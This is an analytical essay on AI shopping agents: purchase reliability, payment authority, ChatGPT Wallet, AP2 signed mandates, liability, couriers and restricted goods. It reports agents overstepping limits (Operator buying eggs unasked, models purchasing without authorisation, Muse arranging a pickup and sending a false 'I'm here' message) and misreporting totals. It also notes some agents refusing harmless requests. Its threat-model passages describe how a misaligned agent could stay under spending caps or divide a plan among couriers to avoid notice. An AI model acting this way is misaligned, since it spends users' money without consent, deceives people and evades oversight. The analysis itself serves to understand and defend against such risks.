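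So the reply fails clearly in only one of these cases, which involved $31.43 and an agent that OpenAI has since replaced. But Shimizu and colleagues found a similar tendency in newer models. They gave sixteen models simulated purchases based on real shoppers' histories and changed the circumstances, usually one at a time. After some changes, the product information no longer settled something the shopper cared about, such as fit. Other changes made the sale final or the price suspiciously low. Fifteen people, acting as the shopper, said whether they would want the agent not to buy, to ask first or to buy automatically.

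The models went ahead in cases where people would have wanted to be asked, some even after recording that the relevant information was missing. When the only warning sign was a seller without ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead, while some models did so at least 93% of the time.

The instructions encouraged this to some extent by telling the models that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. No real money moved, either. But companies that sell shopping agents have an incentive to give them similar instructions, since an agent that keeps asking questions saves its user little time. An agent that puts too much weight on finishing its task can buy something nobody wanted without having any aim of its own, and that is probably what happened with Fowler's eggs.

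### How reliably agents complete purchases

In 2025 agents were poor at shopping but improving quickly. That June, Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who doubts that an AI could take over the physical world, gave Operator a picture of a grocery list. Operator read five bananas as fifteen, left out the Cheerios and added several things that weren't on the list. After Lee corrected the mistakes, it still put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart.

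Lee (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Agent* that a month later OpenAI's next agent got 15 of the 16 items, missing only the onions. It then gave up at the login page. Kroger owns the supermarket, Harris Teeter, which uses a Kroger address for logins, and a safety monitor blocked the page because Lee had never mentioned Kroger. Lee told the agent to let him log in and entered his password, and the agent ordered the groceries. He thought the agent was a great improvement but still nowhere near reliable enough to trust.

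The 2026 measurements vary widely, mainly because they test different things. The least favourable is from April. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. The test software blocked the final request in each task so that no real order went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks overall and 44.2% of those in the daily-life category. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%.

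Many of these failures had little to do with finding the right product. Websites' defences against bots stopped some agents. Others refused harmless requests on safety grounds or stopped just before the last step. A low score can therefore reflect a cautious agent or a website that blocks bots, as well as an incompetent agent.

In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of $7.51 of computing per attempted task at the developer's prices, or about $23 per completed task. That is more than it cost to deliver Fowler's eggs. Qwen 3.5, which finished second, cost about $4 per completed task. Newer models have since replaced most of those that Zhang and colleagues tested, so these figures from last spring may not reflect what today's agents cost.

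Agents do better when the websites cause fewer problems. In *ShopGym* (May 2026), GPT-5 completed 72.7% of tasks on three real online shops. It found the exact product it was looking for every time, but completed only 60.4% of tasks that took many steps. It did worst at looking up the shops' shipping policies, succeeding 11.1% of the time.

In the most recent test, the payment network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, as Roberts (2026) reported in November in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. In each trial, another AI agent played the customer and revealed only part of its list of needs. To succeed, the buying agent had to draw out details, which might include that the television must work with a child's games console, and then buy something that fitted them. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. Those based on Google's Gemini and Meta's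 Muse did best, at 82%, ahead of a Claude agent at 76% and an OpenAI agent at 64%.

Visa's test therefore mostly measures how well an agent understands what a customer wants, so it is hard to compare with Lee's grocery list, where the customer had written everything down. The ranking at the top is also less certain than it looks. Roberts counts 15 shopping trips per agent, but 15 trips can't produce a score of 82%. The scores fit 45 trips, 15 for each of the three products. If so, only three purchases separate the best agents from the Claude agent.

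An 82% success rate may be good enough for a user who looks at the cart before paying, but it is much less useful for a plan that needs many purchases to go right without anyone checking. If the errors are independent, the agent would get ten purchases in a row right only about 14% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but a wrong purchase would already have used up some of the money.

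Shops cause some of the remaining failures. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent on a live website may fail because of its own limits, or because the site blocks it or leaves out information it needs. They tested the merchants rather than the agents, using automated visitors that openly identified themselves. These visitors could not read the home page at 105 of 555 sites (19%), and at 29% of retail sites. The law on blocking shopping agents is unsettled. In August 2026 a US appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts.

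Agents that can get into a shop's site often still can't find the full price. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues could determine the full price, including all charges, at only 18 of 330 merchants with online stores. The study is a pilot, and its automated visitors did not log in or go through a checkout, where more of the price would appear. But it suggests that success rates could rise quite suddenly, without better models, if shops decided they wanted agents' business and published their terms clearly. Instacart's checkout screen seems to have hidden some of the fees, which probably contributed to Operator's wrong total for the eggs.

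## Who has the authority to spend

A child who finds a parent's bank card in a drawer can order a games console. The child knows how to use the shop's website and has a card that works, but doesn't have the parent's permission. The shop probably won't notice, because its software checks the card but not whether the parent agreed to the purchase.

An AI agent can be in the same position. It may have the skill to operate a checkout, and it may hold a payment credential, which is anything that gets a seller's system to accept a charge, such as a card number or the login to an account with a saved card. Payment authority is the power to commit someone's money to a purchase, and only the owner of the money can give it. Operator had the skill and the credential but not the authority when it bought Fowler's eggs, and they were still delivered.

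Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. It gets into the user's shop account with an access token, data that the shop's system accepts as evidence that the user gave the agent access. The user may have approved this access weeks earlier, and it may well cover checkout. Only the agent's company has the instruction not to buy, so the shop accepts the valid token and ships the shirt. Afterwards the shop, the agent's company and the payment service can all produce accurate records, but nothing in them links the charge to the task the user gave.

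A misaligned agent's lack of authority to spend is an obstacle only if someone checks for that authority before the goods ship. The check also has to work when the agent is wrong or dishonest about what its user wants.

### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, having built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, describes how a purchase works:

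1. The user adds a card, which they do only once.
2. The agent prepares an order, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
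5. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card.

The token and the fingerprint solve different problems. The token keeps the card number secret. OpenAI says that neither the agent nor the seller sees the card details, so a dishonest web page can't trick the agent into revealing them. But the token doesn't stop the agent from making a foolish purchase.

The user authorizes the purchase with a fingerprint. The network issues the token only after this approval, so an agent that fails to ask, as Operator did, has no token to pay with.

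This protection covers only purchases that go through Wallet. Many people have cards saved in their shop accounts, and a shop can charge a saved card without a token from OpenAI. If an agent is signed in to such an account, the user again depends on the agent, or on any other software OpenAI runs around it, to stop before placing the order.

A seller can refuse an order even when the user has approved it. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, writes that retailers have tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts and must now tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. The tokens work with existing checkout pages, but the fraud-screening software in front of those pages may decline the order. Other sellers refuse on purpose. According to Constantin, United Airlines said two days before the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets.

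OpenAI intends to stop asking for a fingerprint at every purchase. It expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", as Steele quotes from the announcement, after setting limits on spending, categories of goods or the period in which the agent may buy. OpenAI says these pre-approved purchases would have stronger safeguards than today's, again including biometric checks and records of what the user authorised. Users would then give a fingerprint when they set the limits, possibly long before the agent has chosen anything.

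### Mandates, and an order for $40 of groceries

Limits set in advance are useful only if someone other than the agent can see and enforce them. In the shirt example, the shop could not know about the instruction not to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to fix this. It is an open set of rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment firms send one another.

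AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The user's phone or computer signs a mandate by applying a secret key to its text. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key signed the mandate and that the text has not changed since.

The first version of AP2 had three mandates. For a $40 grocery order, they would look roughly like this:

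| Mandate | What it would contain | Who signs it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | The agent's restatement of the request, the kinds of goods wanted, the cards it may use and an expiry time | The user | The shop, mainly when the user will be absent at the time of purchase |
| Cart mandate | The exact items, the delivery address, the $40 total and the chosen card, in token form | The shop, then the user | The shop, which can keep it as evidence |
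| Payment mandate | The $40 total, the fact that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present | The user | The card network and the bank that issued the card |

Suppose the user is present and asks for the ingredients for an apple pie. The agent restates the request, and the user confirms it. The shop then needs the delivery address, because the fee may depend on it and the price has to be final before anyone signs. The shop creates a cart with $29.50 of food, $6.50 in fees and a $4 tip.

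The shop signs the cart first, which commits it to supplying those items at that price. The agent shows the user the cart and the available cards. After the user picks a card, the agent sends the user to a trusted screen, such as one run by their phone or wallet app, where they approve the purchase and the device signs. The shop's payment processor collects the card credentials from the wallet and sends the charge to the bank. The bank can approve it, decline it or ask the user for another check. If somebody changed the total to $45 along the way, the signature would no longer match.

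Groceries fit this scheme a little awkwardly. If the chosen butter is out of stock, the worker usually substitutes another brand, but the user signed for the first one. The shop would have to treat substitutions as part of the deal or ask the user again.

If the user will be absent, the intent mandate carries the authority instead. The user might ask the agent to buy the ingredients once apples are on sale, for no more than $40 and by Friday. The agent restates the request as it understood it, and the user signs that version. A shop that finds the instruction too vague can insist that the user return. AP2's example is a request for two concert tickets, as close to the stage as possible, for up to $1,000. If three kinds of seat fit the request, the seller can show all three to the user or take a chance and sell the cheapest.

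Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for standards that replace passwords. The newer version has only two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and each can be open or closed. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an open mandate contains the user's limits before a cart exists, and a closed mandate covers one finished cart. In the apple example, the user would sign open mandates containing the $40 limit and the conditions on the goods. When the agent found a suitable cart, it would sign the closed mandates itself and send them with the open ones.

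The shop then has to compare the cart with the user's conditions, and the wallet provider the total with the $40 limit, so an order for $41 fails. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code, not a language model, to make these comparisons. It also bars language models from running the user's approval screen and treats the agent as "a potential attacker".

That is the right assumption for a misaligned agent, because the $40 limit holds whether or not the agent respects it. But it holds only where the shop and the wallet provider have adopted AP2 and run the checks. At any other shop, a saved card still works without that limit.

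### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a cart mandate is good evidence that someone with access to the user's device approved this cart at this price. This improves on the shirt case, where nobody could connect the charge to anything the user had agreed to.

A signed mandate is not evidence that the agent chose well. AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approves the cart without noticing, the mandate lists the wrong shoes and carries the user's signature. Matt Smith's 72 eggs would have produced a valid mandate in the same way.

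The signature also does not show that the user read the cart. A user can approve thirty groceries with a fingerprint in a second, without reading the list. With an intent mandate, the user signs the agent's paraphrase of the request, and a careless reader could sign without noticing that it leaves out the one condition they cared about.

Who holds the signing key also matters. AP2's documentation allows an arrangement in which the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user approves. The shop then has the provider's word that the user agreed, rather than a signature from the user's device. AP2 also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. A company that ran the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would need to isolate them from each other, or a fault in one could undermine the others. The documentation acknowledges other weaknesses. For instance, creating a payment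 token long before a purchase leaves more time for someone to misuse it.

The most important limit for this topic is that anyone who adds a new kind of condition to AP2 has to supply an exact procedure for evaluating it. Such a procedure is easy to write for a price, a seller or a product code. It is hard to imagine one for "apples that are good in a pie", and harder still for "nothing I would object to if I knew why you wanted it". A mandate can therefore stop a misaligned agent from spending $400 on groceries when the limit is $40, but it can't stop the agent from buying $40 of ordinary groceries for some purpose of its own, because that purchase meets every condition.

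### Where people draw the line

Shimizu and colleagues, whose simulated purchases showed models going ahead when people would have wanted them to ask first, also measured how much freedom people would give an agent. They assumed the agent was technically able to pay and asked when it should pay.

The cases came from real Amazon clothing reviews and Booking.com hotel reviews. Ten clothing shoppers and five hotel guests each appeared in 18 versions, for a total of 270 cases. Fifteen people judged the cases and gave 1,110 answers in total.

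In the most favourable version, the item suited the shopper, the product information was complete, the price was normal and returns were allowed. Even then, only 26 of 63 answers were that the agent could buy automatically. Another 33 were that it should ask first, and 4 were that it should not buy at all.

That is 41% in favour of an automatic purchase, well above the roughly one in ten in the consulting firm Accenture's survey, which Shimizu and colleagues cite. The two results are broadly compatible, since people who dislike the general idea of an AI spending their money may accept a particular purchase when everything about it looks fine. The fifteen judges also came mostly from the researchers' circle, and one was on the team, so the 41% may not hold for the public.

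The judges allowed the agent to book hotels automatically about half the time, but to buy clothes automatically only a quarter of the time. They also disagreed a great deal among themselves, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A single default setting would therefore be wrong for many customers.

The sixteen models bought far too often without authorisation. When a judge had not authorised an automatic purchase, Gemini 2.5 Pro still made one 39% of the time, the lowest rate. GPT-5.5 did so 51% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest rate, 87%. None of the sixteen belongs to OpenAI's current GPT-6 family, so today's products may do better or worse.

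When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, the models bought the item in only 0.4% of cases. They were far less sensitive to the shopper's taste, and still bought 89% of the time when told that an item was a poor match for it.

This is encouraging for spending limits and discouraging for looser kinds of permission. A numerical limit is easy for a model to follow and, as in AP2, easy for other software to enforce. An instruction like "Buy me something I'd like" is hard to follow and hard to enforce. However, the price result comes from models that were trying to do their task, so it shows that they understand a limit but doesn't show that a misaligned agent would keep to one that nobody enforced.

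The wording of the user's instruction also made a large difference. The experiment used five versions, ranging from buying only if certain to just buying the best match. In the clothing cases with missing or conflicting information, the models held off buying essentially every time under the most cautious wording, but only 60% of the time under the most permissive. A user who tires of questions and tells the agent to stop asking may be giving up more control over purchases than they realise.

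### Approving every purchase or setting limits in advance

If a person must approve every purchase, they can object before the agent spends any money. This is the stronger protection in theory, and most companies have started with it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects people will still approve most agent purchases at first, after getting a notification.

Checking every cart takes effort, and users who approve purchases by reflex, as Meta's executives feared Muse's users would, add little protection.

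Some products already offer standing permission, in which the user sets limits once and the agent then buys without asking. Fortune (2026) reported in July that PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, lets users cap an agent's purchases at $100 or require a notice before each one. OpenAI's coding agents might eventually buy computing power and other online services within limits that users set, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

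A cap of $40 per order keeps a single mistake small, but an agent that orders every week can still spend $2,080 in a year without exceeding it. A limit on total spending over a period can prevent this, as can an early expiry date. AP2 recommends that open mandates last only as long as the agent needs for its task. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the company's earlier payment token for Instant Checkout had a maximum amount and an expiry, and the agent could use it only once.

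Rules that users write for themselves may not protect them well. Shimizu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ting Yan, who found that such rules did worse than having users approve each action. Users in Yan's study also tended to choose "ask" even when they could write explicit rules. This makes sense because it's hard to list every unwanted purchase in advance, and most people wouldn't think to write a rule like "no more than one carton of eggs".

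Shimizu and colleagues had more success when they turned each judge's answers into a short list of conditions, such as asking first when returns weren't possible, and gave the list to the models. Unauthorised purchases fell by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 74% to 20%, though Qwen3-Next-80B still made such purchases 48% of the time. But the models also failed to make 36% of the purchases that the judges would have allowed, up from 15%. Because the rules came from the same cases that the models then faced, the test measures how well models follow a good set of rules and doesn't show how easy it is to write one.

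One compromise is to let software decide when to ask the user. The researchers gave a second, cheaper model only the shopper's main concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the system asked the user before buying. Under the most permissive instruction, this caught every purchase with missing or conflicting information. It asked 181 questions across all the models and cases, compared with 657 if it had always asked.

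That saves a lot of effort, but the researchers had planted the problem that the second model was looking for, and they hadn't tried the method on a real shop's website. It also wouldn't help with a purchase that was well documented but unwanted for some other reason.

For groceries, I expect a mixture to prevail, with a small standing budget for things the household buys every week and approval required for anything new or expensive.

 

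With standing permission, a misaligned agent no longer needs a person to approve each order. It only has to stay within limits on amounts, sellers and categories, and an agent that buys slowly could do that for a long time. OpenAI's plan to let users delegate purchases entirely therefore matters more than Wallet itself to the argument that software can turn money into physical effects.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

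In the United States, a user whose AI shopping agent places an order may well have made a binding contract, even if half the order is wrong when it arrives. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that covers contracts made by "electronic agents". The term is broad enough to include AI shopping agents, and they can probably commit their users to purchases that no person has reviewed.

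An important exception lets a person get out of a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and a company can't remove this right in its terms of service. But the model law's wording concerns errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so a court might not extend it to a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

If the exception does apply, an approval screen protects the seller as well as the user. Someone who saw the cart and pressed the button had more of an opportunity to correct the order than someone whose agent bought under a standing permission, and will find it harder to back out later. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep asking for approval, even if customers find it tedious.

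Card protections help with some mistakes. Buyers who use ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's usual rights in eligible disputes, and Constantin gives the example of a defective item. But an unwanted carton of eggs isn't defective, so the buyer would have to argue that they never authorised the purchase, and the record of their fingerprint would be evidence against them.

AP2 supplies evidence for such arguments but doesn't settle them. Comparing the mandate with the order would show whether the agent exceeded a signed limit, and the mandate would also show if the user signed for the wrong item. The first version of AP2 suggested that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the seller or the card's issuer, but it left the rules to each payment network. The newer version doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. As Luitel notes, it also doesn't specify how long companies must keep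 the evidence.

Most of these arrangements assign no responsibility to the company behind the agent. Under OpenAI's specification for its earlier checkout, the merchant and its payment processor remained responsible for refunds and chargebacks (payments reversed by a bank). Agent companies can also disclaim responsibility in their terms, although the Future of Privacy Forum warns that courts may not enforce a disclaimer that puts everything on the user. These incentives are poor because the agent's company has the most control over the number of mistaken orders, since it decides how readily the agent buys and how often it asks for approval, but the shop or the user will usually pay for them.

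For $40 of groceries, the shop may refund the money because an argument would cost more. Larger sums will need clearer rules. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does when acting with a user's limited, revocable permission. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. Luitel criticises the bill for not expressly requiring anyone to link the records of the agent's company, the shop and the payment service. The lack of such a link was the whole difficulty with the shirt. NIST's first project on agents' identity and permissions, proposed in February, covers agents working inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

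## Delivery addresses and human couriers

An agent with permission to spend $40 can buy flour, but the order needs an address that a courier can find. It also isn't much use unless somebody there takes the flour indoors and uses it.

### What an address ties down

Most shopping agents send groceries to the user's home, so the user or someone they live with will discover an unwanted order when it arrives. Fowler would have found out about his eggs this way even if his phone hadn't alerted him to the purchase.

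A delivery address also gives investigators a lead. A payment token can hide a card number from a seller, but the courier still needs the address. If four shops deliver to the same house, their records all contain that address, which investigators can usually trace to the people who live there.

Getting an object delivered is also much easier than getting anything done with it. If an agent orders flour and apples for a pie, somebody still has to carry them in, peel the apples and light the oven, while the agent can only supply the recipe. Claudius could buy stock for its kiosk in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, but the reporter had to shelve it. An agent with a use for an object would therefore need a second person after the courier. That person would spend longer with the object and have more reason to ask what it was for.

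Needing a delivery address is less of an obstacle when the agent buys a service. A house painter brings the paint and does the work, so nobody has to receive or store anything, and the person who pays doesn't have to own the house. Uber's *What is Errands by the hour* describes a similar service that let customers book a driver's time, enter several stops and change them during the trip. The customer had to stay near a phone in case the driver had questions, and Uber's list of items banned from package delivery still applied.

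Gifts weaken the link between the address and the buyer. When Instacart (2025) began promoting orders through AI agents, its suggestions included sending a care package. The address on such an order identifies the recipient, who may know nothing about it. But the recipient can use the contents, throw them away or ask who sent them, so the sender has little control over what happens after delivery.

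A parcel locker can accept a delivery when nobody is at home, but somebody still has to collect the parcel.

### The keyboard buyer in Toronto

In late September 2026, within days of Muse's launch, the agent got a stranger to travel to its user's building without buying anything.

The user was Matt Robb, who lives in Toronto and reviews consumer technology online. He wanted to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, and let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes him as saying he went into it "like a guinea pig".

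Robb entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Muse then negotiated with a buyer, accepted an offer that Robb later called "a lowball price", gave out the address and arranged a pickup. Robb says Muse did all this without his knowledge.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, describes the evening from a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try another day. Late that night, Robb learned from Muse what had happened and told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

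The times come from Muse's own summary, and agents can misreport what they have done, as Operator did with the total for Fowler's eggs. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) gives the times some support. It relays a report by *The Guardian*, which reviewed messages from the exchange and found that the buyer waited about 20 minutes.

The false message at 9:27 may not have been a lie, although that made no difference to the buyer. Muse called it an auto-reply, and software can send a cheerful stock answer without any record of where the seller is.

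### What Robb had authorised

David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

For some weeks it was unclear who was right. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used one he had already given.

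Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could send replies without a new prompt each time. According to EconoTimes, he learned after reviewing the activity with Meta that this permission covered a reply template with the address in it. He had assumed that letting Muse answer questions did not also let it invite somebody over, and that it would check with him before accepting an offer. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

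Both men can be right. Robb did choose the setting, and sellers expect to give a buyer the pickup address eventually. But probably few sellers who choose "Allow Always" mean that a buyer may come on an evening when they are out. Arntz (2026) warns in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or to commit the user to a meeting, which is a fair description of what happened here.

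Meta's rules for when Muse needs approval are also odd. Muse was supposed to ask Robb before buying a keyboard, but a permission to answer messages allowed it to sell his and send a stranger to his building.

Muse made at least one error that its permissions don't explain. For another item, it seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the mistake to Grantham-Philips. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he says he would consider turning it back on.

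### Moving a person with messages

In one respect, the case is better evidence than a grocery order, because messages from software led a person to go to a building even though no money changed hands and no delivery firm sent a worker. The person was still there eleven minutes after the software sent a false message that the seller was at home.

This example also bears on Timothy B. Lee's argument that an AI would struggle to win people's loyalty. The buyer wanted a keyboard that was really for sale. He needed no loyalty to Muse, and may not have known that Muse was involved. People often go to strangers' homes for reasons like this. In March, when introducing an earlier AI tool for answering buyers, Meta (2026) counted more than 3.5 million new Marketplace listings a day in the United States and Canada.

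But the buyer only stood outside for 23 minutes and went home. Muse could bring him there by offering something he wanted, but nothing in the episode suggests that it could have got him to do anything strange once he arrived. Robb, whose building has security, told Grantham-Philips that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. That is true, although the danger would come mostly from the stranger.

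### What couriers can see, and when they can refuse

The buyer in Toronto at least knew what he had come to collect. A courier often doesn't.

When DoorDash, an American delivery company, offers a courier a job, the app shows the type of service, pickup and drop-off locations, estimated time and minimum pay. The company's list of key details doesn't include the contents of the order. According to DoorDash's *Solutions to Common Live Dashing Issues*, couriers must not open a sealed bag, even to check that everything is there. A courier who opens packaging can lose their account.

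Customers have good reason to want this rule, since few people would like a stranger looking through their food. But it means the courier may know less about an order than almost anyone else involved.

Workers who pick the items know more about an order than couriers who only deliver it. An Instacart worker would notice an order for 72 eggs, but would have no reason to think it was a mistake, because bakers and large families also buy that many.

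Some couriers have a legal right to more information. Fair Work Center's *How does the minimum pay work?* explains that apps in Seattle must tell workers about the physical labour an offer involves, such as the weight of the goods and the flights of stairs, and about certain unsealed contents. According to the National Law Review, companies must disclose contents only if they can reasonably find out what they are. These rules are part of a minimum pay law and help workers decide whether a job is worth taking, but they reveal much less about the customer's purpose.

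Couriers generally have a broad right to turn down work. DoorDash treats its couriers as independent contractors, who may decline any offer. They are freest to refuse at this stage, but they haven't seen the package yet, so they have the least reason to. After accepting an offer, they may occasionally cancel, but only before they pick up the goods, and they can lose their accounts if they cancel too often.

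Seattle's more generous rules let workers refuse offers without penalty and cancel with cause after accepting, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance Questions and Answers* (2025). Uber also lets drivers who carry packages cancel for any reason. Uber's *I had an issue with my package delivery* gives as examples packages that are too heavy or contain a prohibited item.

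A courier's refusal may not stop an order, because the app can offer the job to another courier, who sees the same few details and probably never learns why the first one refused. The right to refuse mainly protects the courier. It protects other people only if the courier also reports the problem or enough couriers refuse.

DoorDash also bars couriers from accepting payment for anything a customer requests outside the formal offer. This rule matters more to whether software can get an object used as well as delivered, because a courier dropping off groceries is not allowed to take another $20 for an odd job the customer requests by message. Some couriers surely break the rule, but they risk losing their accounts.

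### Why nobody sees the whole plan

Suppose somebody planning a surprise party orders a cake from a bakery, forty chairs from a hire firm and balloons from another shop. The driver delivering the chairs might guess that they are for a wedding or a funeral, though nobody has lied to any of the drivers. Each can do the job without knowing about the party, because firms divided up this kind of work long ago to save money.

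A misaligned agent would benefit from the same arrangement without having to set it up. An honest courier offers no protection if their own part of the plan looks innocent.

Dividing a plan among several workers helps keep it secret, but sending everything to one address undoes much of that secrecy. If a cake, chairs and balloons are all delivered to the same room, anyone who walks in will work out that there is going to be a party. Even if the parts of a plan went to different places, somebody would have to bring them together before they were useful, and that person would see them all. There may be no such person if the parts never need to be combined, as with a series of separate services.

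Couriers notice odd orders. Entrepreneur's *Uber Courier Drivers Are Concerned Their Cars Are Being Used* describes drivers for Uber's package service who suspected they were carrying drugs. Police in Chicago and the Tampa area said they had seen such cases, but several other departments, including those in Houston and Washington, D.C., said it wasn't an issue.

Drivers who noticed a suspicious package didn't always refuse it. A driver in Miami pointed out that the other party knows a courier's first name, car and licence plate. Asked to choose between morality and safety, the driver said, "You have to choose your safety." Another driver, who had never worked for the package service, thought he would probably be comfortable taking a suspicious item to the police.

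These few drivers' remarks don't show how often couriers report a package, but they suggest that couriers are a less dependable check than their right to refuse implies. A courier who can't tell that the customer is an AI agent has the same reasons to be afraid as when the customer is human.

### Handing over, and keeping records

How much a courier learns at the door depends on the kind of delivery. Uber's *Item delivery* tells couriers to check that they have the right person before handing over the item, and some trips also require a PIN. If nobody appears, Uber recommends waiting ten minutes and then asking the sender what to do. If that fails, the courier cancels the delivery and arranges to return the item. An agent that sent a package to an empty house would get it back, or at least a message that it had to answer.

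With contactless delivery, which many people use for groceries and meals, nobody has to open the door. The courier leaves the order somewhere safe, takes a photo and goes. The exception is age-restricted goods, which couriers for companies such as DiDi must hand over in person or take back.

The courier's photo is still a record of the delivery. In *No-Contact Delivery Requests*, DoorDash rejects pictures that show only the food or only the building, presumably because neither shows where the courier left the order.

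Some laws require further records, mostly to make sure that couriers are paid properly. Colorado's *House Bill 24-1129* (2024) gives drivers access for at least a year to a record of each delivery's time and distance and, if it was cancelled, of who cancelled it. In Seattle, companies must send workers an electronic receipt within 24 hours of each job and give the city regular access to certain records. An investigator could use such records to find out who drove where, and the companies' order histories to find out what each driver carried.

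Records don't stop the first delivery, but they let a company compare many orders. If ten couriers each made one delivery to the same address, the platform could review all ten, while each courier would know about only one. Parcel firms can sometimes inspect the contents as well. UPS reserves the right to open and inspect any package it carries, according to Best Life's *UPS Says It Will Toss Your Package If You Do This*. If anyone recognises a harmful pattern in ordinary deliveries, it will more likely be a company employee reviewing orders than a courier. That employee would still need a reason to look, and would see only the orders that went through the company.

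### Delivery robots and drones

Robots and drones could replace couriers, but people still carry nearly all deliveries. In late 2025 Starship Technologies had about 2,700 small wheeled robots that travel along pavements, and it had made around nine million deliveries in total. Zipline, one of the largest drone-delivery companies, had made about two million by early 2026, many of them of medical supplies in Africa. DoorDash customers placed more than 770 million orders in the third quarter of 2025 alone, and Starship's all-time total is a little over 1% of that.

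These figures are about a year old, and robot fleets have been growing. But even after a tenfold increase, human couriers would still do the great majority of the work.

Replacing a courier with a robot removes a possible witness who might become suspicious of a package. The loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because a courier delivering a sealed bag for a contactless order sees very little. Pavement robots also typically need somebody to come out, unlock the lid and take the goods, whereas a courier can leave a bag on the step. Robots carry cameras and report their position to the company that runs them, so they may well leave a better record than a person would.

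A person still has to load a delivery robot, usually a shop or kitchen worker who knows what is in the bag. Automating the packing would therefore remove a stronger check than automating the journey, because the machine replacing that worker would only match the goods to a list.

Robots also weaken the dependence version of the objection, though not by much so far. If machines packed and carried an order, there would be no packer or courier to refuse it. The firm that owned the machines could still refuse by switching them off or blocking the customer, but someone there would first have to notice a reason to do so.

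## Identity checks and restricted goods

A seller can refuse an order before anyone packs it, and usually leaves that decision to software. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to add a bottle of wine, a restricted good, to the weekly groceries. Restricted goods are products that a law, shop or platform bans from sale or limits to buyers who pass a check. The seller may want answers to four separate questions before packing the wine.

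| Question | Who usually checks? | When? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this account real? | The shop, its fraud-screening company and the bank that issued the card | When the customer opens the account, and again at payment | Past orders, the card's security code, the billing address and the visitor's behaviour on the site |
| Is this software an approved agent? | A card network, then the shop or the company that filters its web traffic | Before the network approves the agent, then whenever the agent visits | The agent's security and privacy practices, then a digital signature |
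| Is the buyer old enough, or licensed? | The seller and whoever makes the delivery | At checkout, at the door or both; for trade buyers, before the first order | An identity document or a trade permit |
| May anyone sell this item here? | The platform, relying heavily on the shop's own labels | Before the item goes on sale | A list of prohibited goods and the shop's product data |

When an order passes one check, the seller still knows little about whether it would pass the others. An approved agent can be working for a fifteen-year-old, and a real account can belong to an adult whose agent has misread the shopping list. None of the checks covers what the buyer intends to do with the goods.

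### Fraud scoring

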